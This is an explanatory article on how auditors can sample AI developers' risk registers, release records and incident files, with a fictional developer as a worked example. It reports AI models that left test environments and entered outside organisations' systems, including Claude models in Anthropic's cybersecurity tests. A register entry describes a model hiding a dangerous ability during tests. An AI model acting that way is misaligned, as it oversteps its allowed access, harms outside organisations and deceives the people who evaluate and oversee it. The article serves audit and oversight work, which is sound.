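# Sampling AI development records for audit: top residual risks, random selection and sample size

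## The records, the auditors and the basic terms

Audit sampling means testing part of a set of records to reach a conclusion about the whole set. Financial auditors have relied on it for decades because nobody can check every invoice of a large company. Auditors of advanced AI developers face the same difficulty. A developer keeps a list of the risks it has identified, a file for each model it deploys and a file for each incident, and over a year these add up to hundreds of documents. An auditor has time to trace only a few dozen of them back to the underlying evidence and question the staff involved.

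The way the auditor picks those few dozen items determines what they can state in the audit report. Reading the forty items with the highest risk scores tells the auditor a lot about those items but nothing firm about the rest. If the auditor instead draws forty at random, they can estimate how common failures are across the whole set, but they may miss the most dangerous item.

For example, a fictional developer called Larkfield has 80 entries in its risk register, 30 release records and 600 incident files in one year, or 710 items in total. If it takes one person a working day to test an item thoroughly, a single auditor would need about three years to test them all. Two auditors with four weeks on site can test 40 items, or 5.6 percent.

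### Three kinds of record

A risk register is a developer's list of identified risks, each with a score, an owner and the controls meant to reduce it. Entry 17 in Larkfield's register is the risk that a user gets the company's model to help break into a water utility's control system. The head of safeguards owns this risk, and the entry lists two controls. A second model, called a classifier, screens requests and blocks dangerous ones, and each week staff review the accounts it has flagged. Larkfield scores the risk at 20 out of 25 before controls. The residual risk, which is the score after controls, is 8. An auditor asks whether both controls ran throughout the year as described, and whether they justify the drop from 20 to 8.

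A release record is the file showing which tests, approvals and safeguards preceded the release or internal use of a model. Larkfield's safety framework, its written policy on dangerous capabilities, requires staff to test the final version of each model and a release committee to approve the model in writing before anyone deploys it. The auditor checks whether the committee approved the release before deployment and whether it relied on the evidence that the framework requires. Record 12 holds a test report dated March 3, a committee approval dated March 9 and a deployment log that begins on March 8, so the approval came one day after deployment began. If the March 3 report describes an earlier version of the model than the one deployed, the committee also relied on the wrong evidence, which would have broken the framework's rules even if the approval had come on time.

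An incident file is the record of one safety or security incident, from detection to cause, correction and reporting. In Larkfield's file 241, an alert on May 2 shows that an outsider has used an employee's access token to query an unreleased model. The security team revokes the token within two hours, traces the leak to a shared notebook and writes that tokens will expire after one day from then on. An auditor asks whether the team found the real cause, informed the right people in time and made the change it wrote down. The file can look complete while tokens still last for months, so the auditor also has to check the token settings.

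### Who audits, and under what duty

As of December 2026, several overlapping arrangements, most of them new, send auditors to these records. The most prominent in the United States is an accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the White House in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord set no dates, but the companies have since agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards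 for those controls in place and aims to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

Auditors need something to test records against, and those who start work in early January may find that the minimum standards do not exist yet. Until they do, the company's own framework is the obvious choice. The auditors have no fixed deadline, according to Stan, and none of the five commitments in the White House statement specifies a method for choosing what to test.

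Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also objects that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and so stands to gain from stricter entry requirements, but the accord does leave these terms undefined. Desai also warns that if major risks fall outside an assessment's scope, customers may take a limited finding for a broad endorsement. Readers could make the same mistake with a report on forty hand-picked files.

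In Europe the duty falls more on the company and its board than on an outsider. Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice accept its eighth commitment, which covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, explain that a signatory must assign and document responsibility for assessing how it identifies, reduces and monitors these risks. The results go to the board or an equivalent body. They read the Code as letting the company decide who does this work and how to organise it.

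American state law has so far concentrated on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025, required large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and report critical safety incidents to the state. As enacted, it did not require developers to hire an outside auditor, so it had no rule on how an auditor should select files. The published framework still gives an auditor a firmer basis for judging a company than an internal memo would, because the company is bound by it. A developer can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for the management systems that companies use to govern their AI. An outside certification body then audits the company's policies, risk assessments and reviews against the standard.

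Internal audit is the oldest of these arrangements. It is a company function, sometimes partly or fully outsourced, that examines governance and controls and reports directly to the board. Gomez and colleagues trace the discipline to the 1930s and note that it is now normal in listed firms and banks. Internal auditors usually work from a board-approved plan based on the company's risk profile instead of visiting every department in rotation. So they have often already selected areas by risk before they sample any records. If the year's plan covers cyber misuse but leaves out the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), even a random sample of records within the plan cannot produce a finding about weight security.

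It is less clear how much of this work reaches the three kinds of record. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found that outside assurance consisted mostly of security certificates and tests of particular model capabilities. They saw little evidence that it covered organisational controls or whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. It also largely excluded internal use of models before release, which is one reason to count internal uses among the release records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much broader audits, in which independent third parties would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its stated policies, regulations and best practice. They would have secure access to non-public material, including governance records. New releases and serious incidents would prompt extra reviews between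 the periodic ones. The paper also proposes a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of companies listed in the United States.

Financial auditing is a natural model because the detailed rules on choosing items come from that field. Those rules bind auditors of company accounts, but an auditor of AI safety adopts them by choice. Much of their content concerns sums of money and has no counterpart at Larkfield. The parts on testing controls transfer with little change, because checking for a missing signature works the same way for a model release as for a payment.

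### Population, control, deviation and assurance

A population is the complete set of items about which the auditor wants to draw a conclusion. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British edition of the international standard on audit sampling, has almost the same definition. Larkfield's records form three populations, and a result from one does not apply to another. For example, finding no errors in thirty release records provides no evidence about the incident files.

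The register needs more care because an auditor can ask two different questions about it. If the question is what share of entries list controls that match reality, the items are the 80 entries. But if the question is whether staff carried out the weekly review that entry 17 relies on, the items are the 52 weeks in the year when it should have taken place. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, calls this second kind of population the occurrences of a control. An auditor who marks entry 17 as sound after looking at one week's review has used only one of those 52 items to answer the first question.

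A control is a procedure or safeguard meant to prevent, detect or reduce a risk. To test one, the auditor looks for evidence that it operated. The PCAOB gives the example of inspecting records for evidence of authorization, and an auditor checks a release record for nearly the same thing. Interviews can add to such evidence but seldom replace it. Under AS 1105, asking company staff is not enough by itself to conclude that a control works. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500, Audit Evidence* (2023), the Irish edition of the international standard ISA 500, contains the same rule for ordinary cases.

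PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, notes that sampling generally does not apply to controls that depend on keeping duties apart or that produce no documents. For example, Larkfield might have a rule that nobody who can copy model weights may also edit the access logs. That rule leaves no records to sample, so the auditor checks the system's permissions directly.

A deviation is an item that fails the auditor's test. Before opening the files, the auditor has to define the test. The auditor also sets the tolerable rate, which is the highest acceptable share of deviations in the population. Record 12 is a deviation because Larkfield's framework calls for written approval before deployment and the approval came a day late. The late approval does not prove that the release was unsafe or that the committee had not agreed to it. Its members may have agreed by telephone on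 March 7 and signed two days later. Similarly, the PCAOB notes that a payment without evidence of approval may still have been properly authorized. It therefore expects errors in the accounts to occur at a lower rate than deviations. A deviation rate of 10 percent in Larkfield's release records would mean that the approval procedure failed one time in ten, but comparing dates cannot show how many of those releases were dangerous.

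At the end of an audit, the auditor delivers assurance, which Gomez and colleagues, following the Institute of Internal Auditors, define as evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls are effective. Assurance falls short of certainty. Financial auditors aim for "reasonable assurance", which means enough evidence to reduce the chance of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level. Brundage and colleagues use a four-level scale for how much confidence different audits of AI developers can give, and consider the top two levels out of reach for now.

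The standards distinguish two ways an auditor can reach a wrong opinion. Sampling risk is the chance that the tested items differ from the population and lead the auditor to a different conclusion than testing every item would. It shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers every other cause, such as choosing an unsuitable test or failing to recognise a deviation in a tested item, and testing more items does not reduce it. If Larkfield's auditors compare dates but never check which version of the model the test report describes, they will miss the version mismatch in record 12 whether they read ten release records or all thirty.

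### All items, specific items or a sample

IAASA and the PCAOB both let auditors select all items, select specific items, take a sample, or combine these methods. The IAASB (2026), which writes the international standards, published a draft revision of ISA 500 in August 2026, with comments open until December 15. Its work plan schedules the final version for late 2027, and the existing options apply until then.

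Selecting all items means testing the entire population, or every item in a defined part of it (a take-all group). Under AS 1105, this can make sense when the population consists of a few large items, when there is a significant risk and no other way of selecting items is adequate, or when the auditor can automate the test. IAASA considers testing every item unlikely for tests of controls, which is reasonable where a control operates on thousands of payments. Larkfield's 30 release records are few enough to read in full, but doing so would take 30 of the auditors' 40 days.

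A short program can compare the detection and reporting dates in all 600 incident files in an afternoon, provided that staff filled in both fields. Establishing whether the security team identified the true cause of a leak requires a person to read the file and check it against the logs, so the auditor may test only some of the files on that point. An auditor who runs several tests on one population therefore has to choose a selection method for each test.

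Selecting specific items, or targeted selection, means that the auditor picks items for some feature rather than by chance. The feature may be a high value or risk score, a suspicious or unusual appearance, or a history of error. The auditor may also take everything above a set threshold, or pick a few items to learn how the company works. For Larkfield, an auditor might take the 20 register entries with the highest residual risk, or every incident that involved an unreleased model. This method lets the auditor make sure to include the most serious risks. Few readers would forgive an auditor for missing a register entry that describes a risk of mass harm because a random sample left it out.

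Audit sampling is the third option. ISA (UK) 530 defines it as testing less than the whole population in a way that gives every item a chance of selection, so that the auditor has a reasonable basis for a conclusion about the whole population. AS 2315 recommends it especially where the auditor has no special knowledge of which items are likely to be wrong. The auditor will lack that knowledge for most of Larkfield's 600 incident files, since the bulk of them will be minor and look much alike.

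The standards allow both haphazard and random sampling. In haphazard sampling, the auditor picks files without any system, which the PCAOB accepts as one way to get a representative set of items in some tests. In random sampling, a chance procedure draws the items, and every item has a known, non-zero probability of selection. The auditor can use probability theory to calculate how far the sample may differ from the full set of records only when both conditions hold. An auditor picking haphazardly may unconsciously skip the thickest folders, and no formula can correct for this bias because the selection probabilities are unknown.

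Under both sets of standards, the results of testing specifically selected items, unlike those of sampling, cannot be projected to the population. IAASA adds that such a test therefore provides no audit evidence about the remaining items.

Larkfield's incident files show why the rule is so strict. Suppose the auditors test the 30 most severe of the year's 600 incidents and find 6 deviations, a rate of 20 percent. The other 570 files might all be clean or all be defective, so the true total lies somewhere between 6 and 576, or between 1 and 96 percent of the population. The auditors therefore cannot apply the 20 percent rate to all 600 files and report about 120 deviations. They also cannot tell whether the rate among the minor files is higher or lower than 20 percent. It may be higher because staff take more trouble over serious incidents, or lower because serious incidents are more complicated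 and leave more room for error.

A clean result leaves the same uncertainty. If the 30 most severe files all pass, as many as 570 of the 600, or 95 percent, could still be defective. If the auditors had instead drawn 30 files at random and found no deviation, they could practically rule out a defect rate close to 95 percent. Even if only half of the 600 files were defective, the chance of drawing 30 clean ones at random would be less than one in a billion.

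## Whether the list being sampled is complete

Those odds apply only to the 600 incident files that Larkfield hands to its auditors. If staff never opened a file on an incident, the auditors will not find it by drawing files at random, picking the most severe ones, or even reading all 600.

A list is complete if it contains every item in the population. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses the word in this sense in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its review of the US tax agency's AI systems. It also calls a single record complete if staff have filled in all the relevant fields. A list can be nearly complete in one sense and far from complete in the other. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing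 AI models. Of these, 498 had a model card, the usual document describing a model, but only 376 had any fields on safety. An auditor can notice an empty field by reading the card, but has nothing to read if the whole record is missing.

Suppose Larkfield had 660 incidents but opened files on only 600, and 12 of those files (2 percent) would fail the auditors' test. Staff also failed to record the other 60 incidents, so they mishandled 72 of 660, or 10.9 percent. A larger sample of the files would bring the auditors' estimate closer to 2 percent, not to 10.9 percent. This is a nonsampling risk, and the auditors need a different kind of test to reduce it.

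### From record to fact, and from fact to record

Financial auditors call it vouching when they start from a record and look for the fact behind it, and tracing when they start from a fact and look for its record. Checking the token settings described in file 241 is vouching, and so is asking whether the release committee met before it signed record 12. Vouching exposes records of things that did not happen. To find things that happened without a record, the auditors have to trace, for example by taking a model that appears in the server logs and asking for its release record.

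Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024) reports on a vouching test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) of the Department of Homeland Security's public inventory of AI systems. The inventory listed two uses in cybersecurity, and GAO found that one of them was not AI. Because this kind of test starts from the entries on a list, it can identify entries that don't belong but not systems that were left out.

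GAO also looked for AI uses missing from the IRS's inventory, which listed 126 active uses in June 2025. Its staff went through documents, including some from their other reviews of the agency, and questioned the officials responsible for tools that seemed to be missing. The inventory had left out the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. It also lacked several tools that the criminal investigation unit used to gather online information for its cases, and the unit said it would submit seven more entries. The omissions may have been unintentional, since officials told GAO they knew about the agency's AI rules but not that the rules covered tools bought from contractors.

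GAO did not estimate how many uses were still missing, and could not have done so from examples found this way. About 80 percent of the listed uses involved some kind of contract, and a procurement official said the agency had not yet examined thousands of contracting documents. Drawing a random sample of those documents and checking each for AI would have produced an estimate.

### Independent sources for Larkfield's records

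Tracing works only if the starting point is independent of the list being sampled. If the team that writes Larkfield's release records also supplies the list of deployments, a deployment it forgot will probably be missing from both. The auditors need a source produced by a different process, preferably one that somebody has another reason to keep accurate, such as billing.

For release records, the natural source is the log of the system that loads models onto Larkfield's servers. The log contains a fingerprint for each model, a short code computed from the weights that changes whenever the weights change. The auditors list the distinct fingerprints of all models that answered a request during the year and look for the release record that matches each one.

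To check whether the list of incident files is complete, auditors can start from security alerts. Suppose staff marked 900 alerts as genuine over the year. The auditors draw 50 of them at random and find that 46 lead to an incident file and 4 have no file. That is 8 percent, or about 72 alerts if the rate holds for all 900. The number of missing incidents may be lower, since one incident can set off several alerts.

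Alerts exist only for events that Larkfield's tools detect, so the auditors also want reports from people. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act provides one source of these. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that the act sets up a system for both developers and the public to report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers must notify the state within 15 days of discovering such an incident, or within 24 hours if it presents an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. Large developers must also keep an anonymous channel for employees' reports. Larkfield's auditors can compare the notifications and the employees' reports with the incident files, though neither will help much with minor incidents.

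The risk register is the hardest of the three to check, since a risk that has not yet caused harm leaves no log entry. The auditors can start from facts that imply a risk, such as incidents, capability test results and the tools that Larkfield's models can operate. After the token leak in file 241, for example, the register should have an entry for unauthorised access to unreleased models. This method cannot find a risk that has left no trace, and companies promise little effort to find such risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' published frameworks on 65 criteria. Most scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and the frameworks tended to stick to set categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A register can therefore cover every category in such a framework and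 still omit risks that nobody looked for.

### Test calls in New York City

Auditors can also create an event themselves and check whether a record of it appears. The New York State Comptroller did this in an audit, published in December 2025, concerning New York City's Local Law 144. The law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and post a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it and relied mainly on complaints to find violations. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A low number of complaints on file was therefore weak evidence that there were few violations. Larkfield's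 auditors could run the same test by submitting a few harmless reports, with the board's permission, and counting how many become incident files.

The Comptroller also repeated the department's review of 32 posted bias audits. The department had found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases. DLA Piper adds that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Both reviews examined the same 32 audits, so the difference in their findings is an example of nonsampling risk. Neither review could cover employers that used a hiring tool but posted nothing.

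The city's list of its own AI tools has a similar weakness because it relies on agencies to report their tools themselves, according to a City & State (2026) article on a later Comptroller's report. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools. That may well be progress, but the number of tools listed doesn't measure how many are missing.

### Anthropic's search of past test runs

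The largest published search for unrecorded incidents at an AI developer began after OpenAI reported, on July 21, 2026, that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic started to look for similar events in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six runs, a model had entered the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

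Anthropic and its testing partner had not known about the open connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not detected the activity. An auditor reading the company's incident files in early July would have found none of these cases, however they chose the files. If the auditor had sampled the test runs instead, a random sample of 40 would have had only about a 1 in 600 chance of including any of the six.

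The first search was incomplete because it relied on a list of runs with possible internet access. Anthropic later explained that the AI-assisted search used to compile that list had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity testing. An automatic scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

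This is fairly good evidence that the transcripts contain no fifth case of that kind. However, the first scan excluded 98 percent of the material, so the search would have missed a break-in that left none of the expected signs. Recovering four known cases is a useful check on the method, but four is a small number and the designers already knew what those cases looked like. Anthropic also ran the search itself and used its own model to read the transcripts. METR could test the result in its investigation, because its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

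### What counts as one release

Larkfield's server logs contain 38 distinct fingerprints, eight more than the company's 30 release records, but the number of missing records depends on what counts as a release. The logs also list 57 changes to the safeguards of models already in use, such as a new threshold at which the classifier blocks a request. Larkfield doesn't open release records for these changes.

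| What counts as one item | Items in the year | Items without a record |
|---|---|---|
| A public model name | 5 | 0 |
| A version served to customers | 22 | 2 |
| Any version used by customers or staff | 38 | 8 |
| Any such version, or a change of safeguards | 95 | 65 |

The same 30 records are complete under the first definition but cover only a third of the items under the last. The first definition is the easiest to check but the least informative, because a developer can replace a model and keep its name. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites Google's documentation that one type of Gemini name always points to the latest stable model, and notes that DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" referred to a series of systems over nineteen months. An auditor who matched names to files would accept a single file for all of those systems.

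To count versions, an auditor must decide how much a model has to change before it counts as a new one. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the advocacy group The Midas Project, describes a dispute over this wording. In February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro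 from the start. The timing is consistent with this, but only Google's internal records could prove it. An auditor with access to the server logs could settle the question by comparing the fingerprints of the two models.

Outside observers run into the same problem when they count missing documents. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must publish a summary of the data used to train each general-purpose model. For *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AI Accountability Lab started with the models, looked for their summaries, and judged that about a third of the expected documents did not exist. But some developers publish one summary for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral publish separate ones. OpenAI had a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna and none for GPT 5.6 Sol. The lab concedes that if Sol is built on Luna and does not differ significantly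 from it, the law may not require a second summary. The count of 20 therefore depends partly on how the lab interpreted the law.

Versions used only by staff are easy to leave off the list, because many rules take effect at public release. The California act requires a transparency report for each released model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, although the developer's framework must also cover internal use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that labs used some of their most capable models internally before the public had them, and that recent serious incidents involved unreleased models. The six unrecorded internal versions at Larkfield could therefore matter more than the two unrecorded customer versions.

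A model can also become riskier with no change to its weights, for example when a developer gives it memory and tools and sells it as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four agents in an index kept by its researchers had a system card (a longer kind of model card) written for the agent itself. The unit that Bodkin and colleagues propose for auditing research work is helpful here. They define a contribution by its purpose and effect, whatever its size, so hundreds of code changes can form one item. Larkfield's auditors could likewise count a change of safeguards as a release if it alters what a user can get the model to do. This takes judgement, so they should write down the definition before counting. If the framework is ambiguous, they can report the number of missing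 records under both readings.

### Periods, merged incidents and near misses

The auditors also have to decide which date places an item in the population. If a token leaks in December and the leak is discovered in February, the event date puts it in one year and the detection date puts it in the next. Detection dates suit a test of how staff respond to incidents, because the list is fixed at the end of the year. To count how many incidents happened, the auditors need event dates and must expect late additions. Anthropic's fourth case took about seven months to surface. In August 2022, the IRS's first list of AI uses had 10 entries. GAO found that 43 uses had begun before then but were added to the agency's internal inventory only in 2023 or later. Officials attributed some of the delays to changing rules about what to include.

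Two lists from one organisation can differ for the same reason. MeriTalk reports that the Small Business Administration's first public AI inventory, published in March 2026, listed seven uses. FedScoop reports that an internal list from 2024 had 21, and that federal guidance counts pilots and anything discontinued within the past year. An auditor who asks only for systems "in use" would miss both pilots and discontinued systems. At Larkfield, that wording would leave out a model withdrawn in June, even if it had served customers for five months without approval.

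The result of a check for release documents can depend on when it is done. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card. When Fortune (2025) asked about it in early April, the company replied that it had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". A six-page card appeared three weeks after the release. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers had accused Google of breaking a commitment made at an international summit. OpenAI's system card for its Deep Research tool also came weeks late. A check two weeks after the Gemini release would have recorded a missing document, while a check after four weeks would have recorded a complete set. The auditor should compare the document's date with the release date as well as look for the file. A late public model card does not show that the internal release record was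 late or absent.

Merged files also distort the count. Suppose 590 of Larkfield's files cover one incident each and the other 10 cover 20 each, for a total of 790 incidents. If the 10 merged files all fail the test and the rest pass, the deviation rate is 1.7 percent of files but 25 percent of incidents. Merging can be reasonable. Anthropic counted four runs that attacked the same company as one incident, so its final tally was four incidents in seven runs. That tally excludes a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the testers in that case had given the model internet access on purpose. At the IRS, one inventory entry covered three uses of a tool that helps choose tax returns for audit. GAO wanted separate entries because each use could carry its own risks, while the IRS argued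 that all three had a similar goal. Larkfield's auditors can avoid such arguments by recording how many incidents each file covers and reporting both rates.

Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, raise the same question of scope. Larkfield's policy may not require a file when an employee's token leaks but nobody uses it. The auditors then have no missing record to report, but they should state that their conclusion excludes near misses. Otherwise a company that files every near miss will seem to have more incidents than one that files none.

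### Whether tracked computing power closes the gaps

The largest training runs have less need of this tracing because they cannot go missing unnoticed. Training a leading model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks, and both the developer and its cloud provider meter their use. Suppose Larkfield's cloud bills show 10 million chip-hours for the year and its own job logs account for 9.7 million. A training run that took 4 million chip-hours could not be missing from the logs, because only 300,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for. Auditors need both the provider's bills and the internal logs to make this comparison. Brundage and colleagues include the allocation of computing power among the non-public information that auditors should receive.

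The same gap could hold 150 smaller runs of 2,000 chip-hours each. A run of that size could give an existing model a new skill or weaken its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Other activities need almost no computing power, such as loosening a classifier, giving staff access to an unfinished version or connecting a model to new tools. Even a training run that appears in every log may lack a release record, because the bill doesn't show who used the model afterwards.

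The argument is weakest for incidents. Each of Anthropic's seven runs used a single copy of a model for between 10 and 34 hours, which would not stand out on any bill. The fault was in a network setting, and the evidence was in the transcripts. To find similar events at Larkfield, the auditors would have to start from network logs, permission changes and test transcripts.

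## Selecting the top residual risks

Once Larkfield's auditors have checked that the risk register is reasonably complete, they must choose which of its 80 entries to test. Suppose they set aside ten of their 40 days for the register, which is enough to test ten entries. The obvious choice is the ten that the company ranks as most dangerous, which are easy to identify because every entry already has a score.

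### How a register scores a risk

Larkfield scores each entry's inherent risk, before counting any controls, and its residual risk, after counting them. For each score, staff rate the event's likelihood and severity, both from 1 to 5, and multiply the two numbers. The resulting grid is a risk matrix, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a visual tool for ranking risks by likelihood and potential impact. Some AI developers include basic versions in their safety frameworks.

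| Likelihood | Severity 1 (negligible) | Severity 2 (minor) | Severity 3 (serious) | Severity 4 (severe) | Severity 5 (catastrophic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (almost certain) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 4 (likely) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 (possible) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 (unlikely) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 (rare) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Entry 17, help with a break-in at a water utility, has an inherent score of 20 because the head of safeguards rates its likelihood at 5 and its severity at 4. The classifier and the weekly account review lower the likelihood to 2 but leave the severity at 4, because a successful break-in would do just as much damage. The residual score is therefore 8.

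The grid has 25 cells but only 14 different scores, so many of the 80 entries will tie. If six share tenth place, the auditors need a rule for choosing among them, such as taking the most severe first.

### The case for the top entries

The argument for testing the highest scores is that a few risks account for most of the harm, which is often true. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, estimated the frequency and severity of twelve infections that blood transfusions in Canada could transmit. By their estimates, two of the twelve account for 97 percent of the total risk, though the severity estimates are based on judgement.

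Expert opinion on AI suggests a flatter distribution. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. On average, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments continue as they are. But these are broad categories, such as false information or weapons and cyberattacks. A company's register splits them into much narrower risks, many of which could not cause a catastrophe by themselves.

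Audit time is also scarce, at Larkfield and almost everywhere else. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee each year, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). Tax agencies use risk scores to decide which returns to audit.

If the ranking also tracks harm, testing the top entries is a good use of the auditors' time. Suppose the ten most dangerous entries in Larkfield's register account for 70 percent of the expected harm, and controls fail equally often throughout the register. By testing those ten, the auditors cover 70 percent of the harm that failed controls could cause, compared with an average of 12.5 percent for ten entries drawn at random.

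The argument holds even if the ranking is imperfect. If only five of the ten selected entries belong in the top ten, the auditors still cover about 37 percent, three times as much as with a random draw. Larkfield's staff should be able to do at least that well, since they work with these systems every day. Findings about the top entries are also the most useful, because repairing a broken control on a catastrophic risk prevents more harm than repairing one on a minor risk.

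### What a low residual score assumes

The weak point of this method is that the ranking may not track harm, because a residual score depends on the company's opinion of its own controls. In *MATRA* (2026), a method for assessing threats to AI agents, the assessor estimates how likely each attack is to succeed given the existing security controls. The residual likelihood is high if no control applies and lower if the assessor considers the controls effective.

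An entry can have a low residual score because the risk was small to begin with or because the company believes that a control works. In the second case, the audit is supposed to check that belief. Auditors who test only the entries with the highest residual scores rely on the belief to choose what to check, so they skip entries whose scores are low only because a control that fails in practice was assumed to work.

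Four entries from Larkfield's register show how much this matters.

| Entry | Before controls (likelihood × severity) | After controls | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9: theft of model weights | 5 × 5 = 25 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 20 |
| 17: help with a break-in at a water utility | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 12 |
| 33: a model hides a dangerous ability during tests | 3 × 5 = 15 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 0 |
| 52: gaps in the monitoring of customer accounts | 4 × 3 = 12 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 2 |

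Entry 52 has an unusual control that raises the likelihood of the risk but lowers its severity. Staff restart the monitoring system every night, which makes short gaps almost certain but prevents long ones.

Entry 52 ranks above entry 9 by residual score, at 10 against 5. But the score of 5 for entry 9, theft of the weights, is correct only if Larkfield's security controls work. If they don't, the score is 25. Entry 52 would rise only to 12 if its control failed. Entry 9 therefore depends most on its controls, with a gap of 20 points between its two scores.

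A formula connects the two ways of ranking. Let *R* be the residual score, *G* the gap between the inherent and residual scores, and *p* the chance that the control does not work at all. The expected score is *R* + *pG*, or 5 + 20*p* for entry 9 and 10 + 2*p* for entry 52. If *p* is the same for both, entry 9 is the greater risk when *p* exceeds 5/18, or about 28 percent. The register already contains *R*, so the company has overlooked *pG*, which is ten times larger for entry 9 whatever the value of *p*.

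### Ranking by the gap

Some internal auditors therefore select entries by how far the inherent score exceeds the residual score. They start with the largest gaps and test the controls responsible for them. Gomez and colleagues describe the more common principle of concentrating audit effort where residual risk is highest. But their sample audit plan includes a review of incident response partly because nobody has tested it yet, and this lack of testing is also the main reason for looking at the gap.

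The auditors first ask whether the control could work as designed and then whether it worked in practice, a distinction that Gomez and colleagues also draw. Entry 9 relies on a rule that two employees must approve any copying of model weights. If one administrator can switch the rule off, the design is faulty, and the auditors can report this without checking any approvals. If the design is sound, they compare the year's copies with the approvals. Then they rescore the risk. If the rule lowers the likelihood only from 5 to 3, the residual score is 15 instead of 5.

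When a gap is credited to several controls, the auditors should ask how much each contributes. One control may also protect against several risks, as incident response does in Gomez and colleagues' example. A control that lowers the scores of six entries may be worth testing even if none of the six has a particularly large gap.

The gap is a poor guide to risks that have no effective controls. Entry 33 has the highest residual score in the table and a gap of zero, so auditors who rank the four entries by gap would test it last. Ranking by gap reverses the order given by residual score for all four. The gap also depends on the inherent score, which is an estimate of what would happen without controls that may have been in place for years. Staff who know the selection rule could adjust either score to influence which risks are selected.

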